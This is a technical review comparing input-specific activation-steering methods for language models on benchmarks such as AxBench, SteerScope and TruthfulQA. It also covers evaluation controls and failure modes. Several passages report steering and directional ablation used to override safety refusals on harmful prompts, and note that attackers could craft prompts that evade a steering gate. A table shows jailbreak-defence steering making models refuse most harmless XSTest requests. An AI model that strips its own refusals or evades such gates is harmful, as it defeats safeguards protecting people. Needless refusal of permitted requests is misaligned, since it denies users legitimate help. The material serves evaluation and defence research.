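UniSteer has the highest score in six of the nine rows, using one network per model for all three tasks. But the personality results don't show that steering generally needs more than a single vector. CAA comes within about a point of UniSteer on the largest model, though it does much worse on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. These scores also leave out answers that a judge rated as incoherent, so a method loses little if it often produces them.

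The AxBench test covers only ten requests with ten prompts each, and Shi and colleagues don't compare UniSteer with prompting, HyperSteer or FLAS. UniSteer's scores are lower than FLAS's, but the two were tested on different models and requests. Shi and colleagues also tuned the guidance weight separately for each model and task, whereas FLAS used one setting for every request.

A method that can treat tokens differently should do well on formatting rules, since a rule about the opening words matters only at the start. For such a rule, UniSteer's edits at the first tokens are the most similar to CAA's vector for that rule. The network receives each token's position as an input, so it could learn this pattern without using the activation. The practical gain was small. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of answers that met every automatically checked rule rose from 10.4% to 13.1% with up to ten rules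 per prompt, and stayed at 21.5% with up to five.

Because UniSteer learns a distribution, it can also classify text, which FLAS doesn't do. It moves the text's activation part of the way to noise and back under each candidate description, then chooses the description that best reproduces the original activation. On Qwen 2.5 7B, this separated toxic from non-toxic text with 85% accuracy, compared with 77% for LoReFT and 72% for CAA.

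## Measuring the gain over a single vector

An input-specific method can beat a single vector even if matching vectors to prompts doesn't help. The researchers may have tried more settings for the new method, its vectors may be longer, or the average of those vectors may be a better single vector than the baseline. Most of the runs needed to distinguish these explanations involve no new training.

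### A fair test

The single vector should get its own search over layers and strengths, with as many settings as the new method. Wang and colleagues tried 9 settings of ITI and 45 of each IDEEA rule. They tried 128 settings of CAA on Llama 2 7B, covering all 32 layers at four strengths. Extra settings raise the best score partly by luck. If all the settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error of 2 points, the best of 9 will score about 3.0 points too high and the best of 45 about 4.4. Testing the chosen setting on new prompts, as Wang and colleagues did, removes this bias. The number of settings should still match, because a larger search can find a setting that really is better.

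The next step is to match the size of the vectors. If v is the single vector and v(x) the vector for prompt x, the experimenter rescales v(x) to the length of v:

v(x) ← ‖v‖ v(x) / ‖v(x)‖

If the gain disappears, it came from the length. The opposite test keeps only the part of v(x) along the single vector's direction u, which is (v(x) · u)u. This version can change the strength and sign of the push for each prompt, but always along the same line. If it does as well as the full method, a gate would be enough.

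Abdullaev and colleagues have results that work as a rough size check, from their experiments on overriding refusals. Besides adding CHaRS's vectors, they used them for directional ablation, which deletes the activation's component along a vector:

h ← h − (h · u)u

Here u has length 1, so only its direction matters. On five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, each given 104 harmful prompts, adding the difference of means overrode 459 of 520 refusals and adding CHaRS's vectors overrode 485. Ablation overrode 452 with the difference of means and 464 with CHaRS's vectors. The gain fell from 26 prompts to 12, although the single vector left a similar number of refusals in place both times (61 and 68). The length of its vectors may therefore explain part of CHaRS's advantage, but ablation also differs from addition in other ways.

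To test whether matching vectors to prompts helps, the experimenter can keep the method's vectors but give them to the wrong prompts. This means shuffling a bank's chosen vectors among the test prompts, so that each is used as often as before, or steering each prompt with the vector that a network computed for another one. Shuffling doesn't change the vectors' lengths or their average. If the shuffled version does equally well, the method gains nothing from choosing a vector to suit the prompt.

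Shuffling alone can make the gain look too large, because a wrong vector may do more harm than an average one, as it did with VISTA. Suppose a method finds each prompt's difference vector d exactly. If d′ is the vector from a random other prompt, the squared distance left after shuffling is

E‖d − d′‖² = 2(E‖d‖² − ‖v‖²)

This is twice what the difference of means leaves. For the differences (2,1) and (−2,1), it is 8 instead of 4. The experimenter should therefore also steer every prompt with the average of the method's own vectors. If the method beats the shuffled vectors but not this average, the average is the better choice.

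Prompting can't explain a difference between two steering methods, but it shows whether either is worth using. An oracle vector, where one exists, shows how much there is to gain. With the oracle that Parekh and colleagues built, the gain can be expressed as a share of what is possible:

(input-specific − single) / (oracle − single)

On POPE's popular subset, this is (0.838 − 0.784) / (0.883 − 0.784), or 55%. If an oracle barely beats the single vector, training a better network to predict the oracle's vectors probably won't help.

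A comparison should also cover a range of steering strengths. Jin and colleagues plot scores against strength on Gemma-2-9B, and the instruction-following and fluency grades for FLAS stay high at strengths where those for ReFT-r1 and the difference of means collapse. Since strengths aren't comparable between methods, plotting the wanted effect against the side effects is even better.

The last requirement is to compare the methods input by input. When Weng and colleagues replaced FineSteer's vectors with a single one, the system answered 14 fewer of 409 questions truthfully. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance if the input-specific vectors made 14 answers truthful and none untruthful, but its p-value is about 0.1 if they made 40 truthful and 26 untruthful. Both cases give the same totals, so distinguishing them requires the results for each question.

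Answers to the same request aren't independent either. Averaging Jin and colleagues' 1,000 test answers within each of the 100 requests gives FLAS's score on the 2B model a standard error of 0.024, whereas treating all the answers as independent would give 0.016.

### The published gains

The table shows one result of this test for each of six methods. IDEEA, CHaRS and FineSteer all have results on Qwen 2.5 7B, so the table uses that model for them instead of each method's best case. It uses held-in requests for HyperSteer and FLAS because ReFT-r1 can't steer requests it hasn't been trained on.

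| Method | Model and score | Single vector | Input-specific | Controls present | Controls missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEEA, least perpendicular | Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA truth × info | 0.752 | 0.792 | Same scaling, tuning on separate questions | Equal search, shuffled vectors, prompting |
| CHaRS | Qwen 2.5 7B, refusals overridden | 91.3% | 95.2% | Same pipeline, ablation, general-ability tests | Shuffled vectors, prompting |
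| FineSteer | Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA truthful rate | 50.9% | 54.3% | Same gate and questions | Matched size, shuffled vectors, prompting |
| Learn-to-Steer | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, POPE popular accuracy | 0.784 | 0.838 | Random direction, oracle | Strength-only version, shuffled vectors |
| HyperSteer | Gemma-2-9B, AxBench | 0.751 | 1.091 | Same requests, prompting | Matched size, shuffled and averaged vectors |
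| FLAS | Gemma-2-9B, AxBench | 0.630 | 1.185 | Prompting, strength curves, intervals | Single-vector version, shuffled vectors |

The single vector used for comparison is ITI for IDEEA, the difference of means for CHaRS and FineSteer, the average training target for Learn-to-Steer, the request-only version for HyperSteer, and ReFT-r1 for FLAS.

None of the six studies shuffled its vectors among prompts, so the published results don't show how much of each gain comes from matching vectors to prompts. FLAS has the largest gap in the table, but its baseline, ReFT-r1, is also the least similar to the method it is compared with, because it trains each vector separately. Against HyperSteer's request-only vectors, FLAS's lead falls from 0.555 to 0.434. The remaining lead is still large, but the two methods differ in much more than whether the vector depends on the prompt.

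Averaging these results as percentage gains would be misleading, because the average would depend on how each study defined its score. CHaRS's 4% increase in successes is also a 44% decrease in failures, from 9 prompts to 5. Learn-to-Steer's accuracy rises by 7% while its errors fall by 25%. HyperSteer's score rises by 45%, on a scale where a single zero grade makes an answer's whole score zero. The studies with the lowest baselines would also dominate the average, as Gemma 2 2B dominates IDEEA's.

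An average gain makes sense only across tests that use the same score, because a 0.04 increase on AxBench's scale and a 0.04 increase in accuracy are different amounts of improvement.

### SteerScope

A better way to compare methods is to run them all on the same models, data and tests. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues did this with SteerScope, a suite that covers 23 methods: 19 that steer activations, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. They also included a control that computes a difference of means after randomly shuffling the labels.

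The experiments tested every method on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 requests from the list of feature labels that AxBench uses. For training, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of answers per request, one with the requested content and one without. Full fine-tuning took a lot of compute, so it was run on only 20 requests. Methods that steer a single layer all used layer 20, and for most of them the steering strength was chosen from 14 values.

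SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is AxBench's concept grade, which measures the wanted effect. Eleven measure side effects:

- how well the answer addresses the user's instruction, and how fluent it is
- accuracy on tests of knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and truthfulness
- success at following exactly checkable instructions, such as length limits
- social bias when the question gives enough information to answer, and when it doesn't
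- compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones

The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much the results depend on which examples it gets.

The composite side effect is the average loss over the eleven side-effect metrics:

side effect = (1/11) Σ (unsteered score − steered score) / range

For bias and other metrics where lower is better, the difference has the opposite sign. A value of 0.10 means the model got worse by 10% of each metric's range on average.

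Yang and colleagues then plotted the concept grade against this composite at every strength. On both models, no activation method at any strength had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing greater side effects. The strongest competitor was A-PSR, which raised the concept grade by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

Prompting isn't better than A-PSR in every respect either, because A-PSR expresses concepts more strongly. Someone who needs a very strong effect might accept A-PSR's side effects, and prompting has no strength setting to increase.

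The comparison doesn't depend much on giving the eleven metrics equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings and checked how often some method had both a stronger effect and smaller side effects than prompting. With weights drawn evenly from all possible combinations, this happened in less than 0.2% of cases on either model. When a few metrics carried most of the weight, it rose to 11% on the 2B model and 8% on the 9B model. A user who cares about only one or two kinds of damage may therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

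On the 2B model, small positive steering strengths raised scores on unrelated knowledge tests for some methods, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Side effects therefore depend partly on which concept the vector represents, as well as on the steering strength.

### Where the input-specific methods rank

SteerScope's appendices give separate results for each method. The table shows gains over the unsteered model on English prompts, at the strength Yang and colleagues chose for each method. "Concept" is the gain in the concept grade and "overall" is the gain in AxBench's combined score.

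| Method | 2B, concept | 2B, overall | 9B, concept | 9B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.844 | 1.084 | 1.028 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.947 | 1.410 | 1.180 |
| S-PSR | 0.784 | 0.321 | 1.223 | 0.935 |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.584 | 1.246 | 0.913 |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.615 | 1.150 | 0.854 |
| RePS | 0.919 | 0.633 | 1.387 | 0.879 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.449 | 1.241 | 0.576 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.219 | 0.457 | 0.346 |

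FLAS ranks seventh of the 23 methods by overall gain on the 2B model, and HyperSteer ranks ninth. On the 9B model, HyperSteer is sixth and FLAS eighth. Both methods rank above ReFT-r1 and well above the difference of means, which is consistent with AxBench.

RePS, a stronger baseline, trains one vector per request with a loss that favours answers with the requested content over answers without it. Its overall gain is slightly above both HyperSteer's and FLAS's on the 2B model and between the two on the 9B model. So a better way of training a single vector closes most of the gap that ReFT-r1 leaves. On the 9B model, though, RePS lowers the grade for addressing the instruction by 0.66, compared with 0.44 for HyperSteer and 0.41 for FLAS.

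A-PSR and S-PSR each learn a fixed direction and adapt only the strength, which a gate computes from the activation at each token. A-PSR has the highest overall gain among all 23 methods on both models, but it steers every layer, which gives it an advantage over methods limited to layer 20. S-PSR steers only layer 20. It scores slightly higher than HyperSteer on the 9B model and much lower on the 2B model. For requests like AxBench's, changing the direction for each prompt isn't clearly better than changing only the strength.

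SteerScope is not a fair test in some respects. Yang and colleagues didn't tune the layer, and layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% through the 9B model. They chose steering strengths on the evaluation prompts and considered only five for FLAS. Their version of HyperSteer has four layers, while the original has 34 for Gemma-2-9B. The suite also has no controls with shuffled or averaged vectors, so it ranks whole methods without isolating the effect of input-specific vectors.

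Three of the metrics also depend on GPT-4o-mini's grades. When Wu and colleagues checked the same grading prompts for AxBench, the model's grades correlated with people's at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between one person and another. That check used only five people, who graded 30 texts each.

### How much data each method needs

Yang and colleagues retrained each method on 6, 12, 36 and 72 labelled answers per request and compared the results with those from the full 144. HyperSteer and the difference of means kept a relatively large share of their full effect with only a few labelled answers, while FLAS, A-PSR and ReFT-r1 needed more.

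A separate experiment with 24 answers per request gives the actual sizes of these effects, averaged over five random samples of the data:

| Method | 2B, overall gain | 9B, overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.785 | 1.062 |
| A-PSR | 0.628 | 0.914 |
| RePS | 0.202 | 0.583 |
| HyperSteer | 0.251 | 0.714 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.103 | 0.233 |
| Difference of means | 0.027 | 0.209 |
| FLAS | 0.053 | 0.171 |

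With this little data, HyperSteer clearly beats RePS on the 9B model. This may be partly because it trains a single network on all the requests, so examples for one request can help with another. FLAS also shares a network but does worse than the difference of means on the 9B model, so sharing a network isn't enough to get good results. The difference of means needs little data, but its effect is small to begin with. A-PSR remains the strongest activation method, even though it loses more of its effect than HyperSteer does when data is limited.

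### Why FLAS beats prompting on AxBench

FLAS beats prompting in Jin and colleagues' AxBench results but not in SteerScope. The two benchmarks measure different things. A method can score highest on AxBench while making the model worse at mathematics or more willing to help with harmful requests.

That can't be the whole explanation, because FLAS also trails prompting on AxBench's own score when Yang and colleagues compute it, by 0.23 on the 2B model and 0.17 on the 9B model. A more likely cause is that Yang and colleagues trained FLAS on far fewer requests. In Jin and colleagues' own tests on new requests, FLAS overtook prompting only somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training requests, so a version trained on 500 would probably lose. Among other smaller differences, SteerScope cuts answers off at 128 tokens, which leaves less room to work in the requested content than Jin and colleagues'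 limit of 256.

Yang and colleagues measured side effects only for the 500-request version. The fully trained FLAS might keep its lead over prompting without greater damage elsewhere, but testing that would require measuring it on all eleven side-effect metrics.

### Costs

Training a hypernetwork pays off only if it will serve many requests. Sun and colleagues estimate that one ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion arithmetic operations to train. They then trained HyperSteer on different numbers of requests until it reached the same loss, and fitted a curve to the compute per request:

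compute per request ≈ 87.7 + 1521 e^(−0.0034c)

With 10 requests, HyperSteer needs about 1,560 trillion operations per request, more than twice as many as ReFT-r1. The two need the same number at around 280 requests. With 16,000 requests, HyperSteer needs about 88 trillion per request, less than a seventh of what ReFT-r1 needs. These figures include HyperSteer's training only until it matches ReFT-r1's loss, so a full training run takes more operations.

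The methods take different amounts of time to run. Jin and colleagues timed several of them on Gemma-2-9B, running one prompt at a time on one GPU. The last column shows the total time for a 128-token answer, calculated from their figures.

| Method | Parameters trained | Reading the prompt | Each answer token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | none | 57 ms | 57.2 ms | 7.4 s |
| Difference of means | none | 60 ms | 57.0 ms | 7.4 s |
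| HyperSteer | 9.17 billion | 182 ms | 57.9 ms | 7.6 s |
| FLAS | 255 million | 94 ms | 79.5 ms | 10.3 s |

HyperSteer adds 3% to the time for an answer of this length, while FLAS adds 39%. Jin and colleagues expect faster code to bring FLAS's overhead per token on this model down to 18–22%.

FineSteer's input-specific vectors add almost no time to generation. Weng and colleagues measured 40.43 milliseconds per token, 0.05 more than AlphaSteer, which uses a fixed vector and a learned gate. Over 128 tokens, that difference adds up to about 6 milliseconds. TruthFlow took 0.11 milliseconds more per token than AlphaSteer.

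FineSteer also trained much faster than BiPO, one of its single-vector baselines. On Llama 3 8B, FineSteer took 113 seconds, while BiPO took 8,951 seconds and needed four GPUs. Computing a difference of means takes little compute, but training a single vector on the model's answers can take far more than training a small network that predicts vectors.

Prompting needs no training, though the model has to read a longer prompt. Jin and colleagues point out that AxBench's version also requires a call to GPT-4o-mini to write the instruction for each request. Yang and colleagues also tested a fixed sentence that tells the model to include content related to the concept, which doesn't require this call. Its overall gain on the 9B model was 0.985, close to the 1.028 for instructions written by a language model. On the 2B model, the fixed sentence gained 0.601 and the written instructions gained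 0.844.

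## Finding out where input-specific steering fails

A method can beat a single vector on average and still fail badly on some prompts. Researchers have measured how these methods behave on unfamiliar prompts and on prompts that need no steering. There is much less evidence about wrongly chosen vectors, drift and collapse, but each could be detected with a few extra runs.

### Unfamiliar prompts

In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues changed the language of the prompts. They used 50 requests with 20 prompts each, in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and kept the steering strength that worked best in English. They measured retention, which is the gain in AxBench's combined score in the four other languages divided by the gain in English. Both gains are relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

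The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, with retention on the 9B model for comparison. Instruction loss is the drop in the 0-to-2 grade for addressing the user's question.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Instruction loss, English | Instruction loss, other languages | Retention, 2B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 1.029 | 0.111 | 0.197 | 100% | 95% |
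| A-PSR | 1.312 | 1.339 | 0.484 | 0.585 | 92% | 96% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.671 | 0.319 | 0.562 | 66% | 61% |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.343 | 0.721 | 57% | 76% |
| RePS | 0.919 | 0.893 | 0.479 | 0.820 | 57% | 76% |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.309 | 0.265 | 0.606 | 46% | 88% |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.465 | 0.671 | 0.572 | 43% | 70% |

HyperSteer and FLAS fail differently on the 2B model. With HyperSteer, the answers express the concept as strongly as in English, but the instruction loss doubles, so more answers stray from the question. With FLAS, the answers express the concept less strongly. On the 9B model, FLAS's concept gain falls only from 1.150 to 1.011, and its instruction loss rises as HyperSteer's does. One possible reason FLAS keeps more of the concept on the 9B model is that it ran at T = 2 there, while on the 2B model it ran at T = 2.5, beyond the largest value used in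 training.

HyperSteer's problem probably has little to do with adapting to the prompt. RePS adds one fixed vector per request, and its retention matches HyperSteer's to the nearest percentage point on both models. Instruction loss also rises sharply for ReFT-r1 and the difference of means. Steering may disturb a model more when it answers in a language it knows less well.

Retention can also make a weak method look good. On the 9B model, the difference of means keeps 88% of its gain in the other languages and HyperSteer keeps 76%, but the gains in those languages are 0.305 for the difference of means and 0.698 for HyperSteer.

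Because the prompts are translations of each other, an experimenter could easily test whether the hypernetwork is causing the instruction loss by computing HyperSteer's vector from the English version of a prompt and adding it while the model answers the Chinese version. If the loss shrinks, translating the hypernetwork's input is a remedy. If it doesn't, lowering the strength is more promising, though this would also weaken the concept. The test works only for changes of language, since a prompt on an unfamiliar subject has no familiar version to substitute.

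In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of prompt changes, including role-play instructions, reworded templates and Base64 encoding, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. They chose each method's strength once and kept it fixed. All four methods add the same vector to every input, so the benchmark gives a baseline for adaptive methods but no results for them.

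Its headline measure also has a flaw that anyone extending it to adaptive methods should fix. Ding and colleagues divide the steered model's probability of the target answer under stress by its probability on ordinary prompts, without subtracting what the unsteered model does under the same stress. These are the results for CAA on the refusal questions:

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Base64 | Worst-case retention |
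|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

With Base64, every model ends up near 0.5, the result expected from guessing between two answers, so the models may be unable to read the question. Only Gemma passes the robustness test, because its probability was the lowest to begin with. SteerScope's retention avoids this problem by measuring every gain against the unsteered model on the same prompts.

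The milder changes had mixed effects. A role-play instruction lowered CAA's score on the hallucination questions from 0.78 to 0.67 on Llama 2 7B, but raised its refusal score from 0.75 to 0.86 on Llama 2 13B. So even a fixed vector needs testing with several prompt formats, and with an adaptive method the format may also change the vector.

### Prompts that need no steering

Input-specific steering can work on every jailbreak and still ruin the model's answers to maths questions. Weng and colleagues trained several methods to defend against jailbreaks, then tested the steered models on ordinary tasks. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its score here is the share the model answers. GSM8K and MATH are sets of maths problems.

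| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | Llama, MATH | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B, XSTest | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 92.8% | 51% | 87% | 96.4% | 76% | 97% |
| BiPO | 8.4% | 3% | 16% | 7.2% | 36% | 41% |
| TruthFlow | 66.4% | 28% | 74% | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| FineSteer | 90.6% | 52% | 89% | 96.0% | 75% | 95% |

TruthFlow computes a vector for each prompt, but on Qwen it harmed maths performance more than BiPO's single vector did. It also resisted 97.85% of the jailbreaks, so a test using only harmful prompts would have made it look excellent.

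A network trained only on prompts that need correction outputs some correction even for a maths problem, because its training targets never include zero. A bank has the same limitation, because the nearest-cluster rule always returns a vector and FineSteer's blending weights always add up to 1. In principle, a network could learn when not to steer if training also included ordinary prompts with a target of zero. With squared error, it would then shrink each vector in proportion to the chance that the prompt needs no steering. But the training set would have to cover the wide variety of ordinary prompts.

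FineSteer's gate mostly avoids this by modelling the prompts that do need steering. Weng and colleagues take the activations of these prompts, subtract their mean μ, and find the few main directions along which they vary. For a new prompt with activation h, they compute

s = ‖Vᵀ(h − μ)‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

where the columns of V are those main directions, each of length 1. The score s is the share of the squared distance from the mean that lies along them. If h − μ is (3,4) and the only main direction is horizontal, s is 9/25, or 0.36. They set a threshold that only a small share of the training prompts fall below. A prompt above it gets the full vector, and below it the strength drops quickly towards zero. If examples of ordinary prompts are available, a logistic classifier can turn s into the strength instead.

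Removing the gate on Qwen cut GSM8K accuracy from 95% to 34%. The defence success rate against the attack that disguises requests as tasks such as completing code stayed at 97%, and truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose by about half a point. When Weng and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the input-specific vectors with a single vector, GSM8K accuracy was 94%. So nearly all the protection of GSM8K accuracy comes from choosing when to steer rather than from tailoring the vector to the input.

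The gate also needs fairly little training data. With 2,000 ordinary prompts for training, FineSteer kept Qwen's GSM8K accuracy at 94%, while accuracy fell to 55% with AlphaSteer. AlphaSteer also decides when to steer, but it has to learn a large matrix.

However, s measures only the direction of h − μ, so an activation very close to the mean of the harmful prompts scores 0 if its deviation is at right angles to the main directions, and one very far away scores 1 if its deviation lies exactly along one of them. A limit on the distance ‖h − μ‖ would rule out the second case. Weng and colleagues also point out that an attacker could design harmful prompts that score low and so go unsteered.

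It's therefore worth recording how often the gate opens on prompts that need steering and on prompts that don't. High maths accuracy alone doesn't show that the gate works, because a gate that never opened would produce it too.

### Choosing the wrong vector

In the four-centre example, IDEEA's nearest-cluster rule gives an activation at (100,0) the vector (2,2), although the closest centre, (6,2), is about 94 away. CHaRS has a better default because its bandwidth grows with distance. At (100,0), the two negative centres get weights of 0.49 and 0.51, so the blend is almost exactly the single vector, (1.5,2.5). CHaRS still steers at full strength, though, on an input unlike anything in the training data.

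Inputs between clusters are also a problem, because the nearest-cluster rule may switch vectors from token to token. An experimenter can find both kinds of input by recording the distance d₁ to the nearest centre and the distance d₂ to the nearest centre with a different vector. If d₁ is larger than for almost all examples held out from the training data, the input is outside the clusters. If d₁/d₂ is close to 1, the choice of vector is doubtful. The experimenter has to use the data to decide what counts as close, because distances in high dimensions can all be similar, as Makarov found for tokens in CHaRS.

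The next step is to steer the doubtful prompts with the single vector. If that works better than the selected vectors, the method should fall back to the single vector whenever d₁/d₂ is high. For inputs outside all clusters, adding no vector may be safer. Either rule needs a threshold chosen on separate prompts, and a strict threshold would leave few inputs for the bank to improve.

An experimenter who tries every stored vector on each prompt and counts how often the rule misses the best one will overestimate selection errors, because a vector can look best by chance. Suppose five equally good vectors each have an independent 50% chance of producing a correct answer. At least one will succeed on 97% of prompts (1 − 0.5⁵), so a perfect selector seems to gain 47 points even though the choice of vector makes no difference. To avoid this, the experimenter can sample several answers per vector,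 use half of them to pick the best vector for each prompt, and score that choice on the other half.

A rule can also pick the right cluster but get a poor vector because the cluster has too few pairs. Braun found that most of his datasets needed about 100 pairs before the vector reached a similarity of 0.9 with one built from 500 pairs, and about 150 pairs to reach 0.95. Splitting 250 pairs into five equal clusters leaves only 50 for each. Good clusters should need fewer pairs because they vary less internally. But if vectors built from separate halves of a cluster have low similarity, merging clusters will help more than a better selection rule.

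### Drift

IDEEA's two rules, in their best settings on TruthfulQA, steer between 24 and 96 attention heads, usually spread over many layers. Wang and colleagues fit the clusters at every head using activations from the unsteered model, but during steering the earlier heads' vectors change the later heads' inputs.

In the four-centre example, suppose a later head's activation would be (1,0) without steering. It belongs with (0,0), so the nearest-cluster rule picks (1,3). If steering the earlier heads moves it to (3,0), the rule picks (2,2) instead. Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation but haven't measured its effect.

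To measure drift, an experimenter could run the same text through the model with the earlier heads steered and unsteered, and count how often the vectors chosen for the later heads change. The text must be the same because different wording would also change the activations. A changed choice isn't necessarily a mistake, since an activation that has already moved towards truthfulness may need a different vector. A second test would apply all the choices from an unsteered run in the steered one. If this improves the answers, drift was causing bad choices. This method also works as a remedy, but running the model twice for each token roughly doubles the computation.

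CHaRS, by Abdullaev and colleagues, fits the layers in order, with the earlier ones already steered. This takes less compute at inference. The clusters then match the activations that later layers receive, but only at the strength used for fitting, so changing α requires refitting them. Wang and colleagues suggest steering a single layer instead, as CAA does, which removes the problem between layers. But it also gives up choosing individual heads across the network, and CAA beat ITI on only two of the six models in their TruthfulQA tests.

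Neither remedy deals with activations that drift away from the cluster centres as the answer gets longer. IDEEA computes its clusters from the last token of complete examples but uses them at every token the model generates. A steered answer may also contain phrases that the unsteered model would rarely produce. Plotting the distance to the nearest centre against the position in the answer would show any drift. If the distance grows steadily, adding activations from the middle of steered answers to the clustering data may help.

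### Collapse

A hypernetwork collapses when it outputs nearly the same vector whatever its input. Jin and colleagues added FLAS's similarity penalty to prevent this, but the penalty compares only vectors for different requests, so it doesn't stop the vectors for one request from becoming identical across prompts. If that happened, an input-specific method would become a compute-heavy way of making a single vector for each request.

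The usual sign that vectors barely change with the input is an average cosine similarity close to 1, which HyperSteer's vectors for a request don't reach. But this measure can give a false alarm. The vectors (10,1) and (10,−1) have a similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10,0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions. If the model is sensitive to the second coordinate, this small difference could matter a lot. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so (1,0) and (3,0) have a similarity of 1 even though they push with very different strengths. The experimenter should therefore check the vectors' lengths and their similarities after subtracting the mean, then swap vectors between prompts to see whether the remaining variation affects the answers.

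Different vectors can have similar effects, so it also helps to look at what they do later in the network. Ding and colleagues record how steering changes each input's activation at a later layer, then average the cosine similarity between each change and the mean change. They found that consistent changes aren't a reliable sign of success. In one case, the changes stayed well aligned under stress, but the steering still failed to produce the behaviour.

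Jafari and colleagues directly compare an adaptive method, MetaSteer, with a single vector from CAA. For each of 150 concepts, they average MetaSteer's changes to the last-layer activation over prompts and compute the cosine similarity between that average and the CAA vector. They describe this similarity as the share of the change that CAA captures, but the share of squared length is the square of the cosine, so a similarity of 0.5 means 25%. A value near 1 would suggest that MetaSteer mostly reproduces CAA's difference of means. It wouldn't prove that MetaSteer makes the same change for every prompt, because averaging hides variation. For example, if the CAA vector is (0,1), changes of (2,1) and (−2,1) average to that vector.

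Two of HyperSteer's ten test requests, one for legal terminology and one for phrases from employment contracts, probably should have similar vectors. A similarity penalty strong enough to separate those vectors could make both worse. Forcing vectors to vary across prompts is riskier still, because if the prompt contains no useful information about the direction, the variation would only add noise.

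### Inspecting vectors that change

Researchers can test a fixed vector on thousands of prompts before anyone relies on it, and discard it if they find side effects. A hypernetwork produces a new vector for each prompt, so nobody has tested the exact vector in use.

Sun and colleagues say that steering vectors should be audited and suggest keeping a person involved, but they don't propose a procedure. Of the ten HyperSteer answers they print, five fail to express the request, to follow the prompt, or to do either. They chose these examples, so the proportion doesn't estimate how often HyperSteer fails. They don't compare the vectors behind the failures with those behind the successes. That comparison would show whether bad vectors look unusual. If they do, a system could detect one before the model writes anything and replace it with the average vector for the request.

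Wang and colleagues recommend auditing the outputs instead, and restricting which concepts people can steer. If 300 randomly chosen steered answers show no serious failure, the true rate of serious failures is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is about 3/300). This estimate applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so it gives little assurance against an attacker looking for prompts that cause failures.

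An automatic check could cover every vector. For questions that test general ability, Ding and colleagues compute the gradient of the correct answer's score minus a wrong answer's score, which shows how to change the activation to favour the correct answer. They average these gradients to get a direction g and measure its overlap with the steering vector v as |cos(v, g)|. ITI's greater overlap seemed to explain why it harmed general ability more than CAA did.

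Checking a generated vector takes little more than one dot product, so a system could do it on every prompt and hold back vectors with unusually high overlap. Keeping the sign would be better, because the absolute value doesn't distinguish vectors that favour correct answers from those that favour wrong ones. Even then, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the activation, and strong steering can have other effects.

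A bank is easier to inspect because researchers can test every stored vector in advance. If a method blends them with positive weights that add up to 1, the result lies between the stored vectors and is never longer than the longest one. A mixture of safe vectors could still behave badly, but there are few enough combinations to test a reasonable sample. FineSteer's learned correction removes this guarantee because it can add any amount along its 10 to 15 directions. Capping the length of the correction would restore a limit, but it would probably reduce accuracy somewhat on prompts that the stored vectors don't fit.
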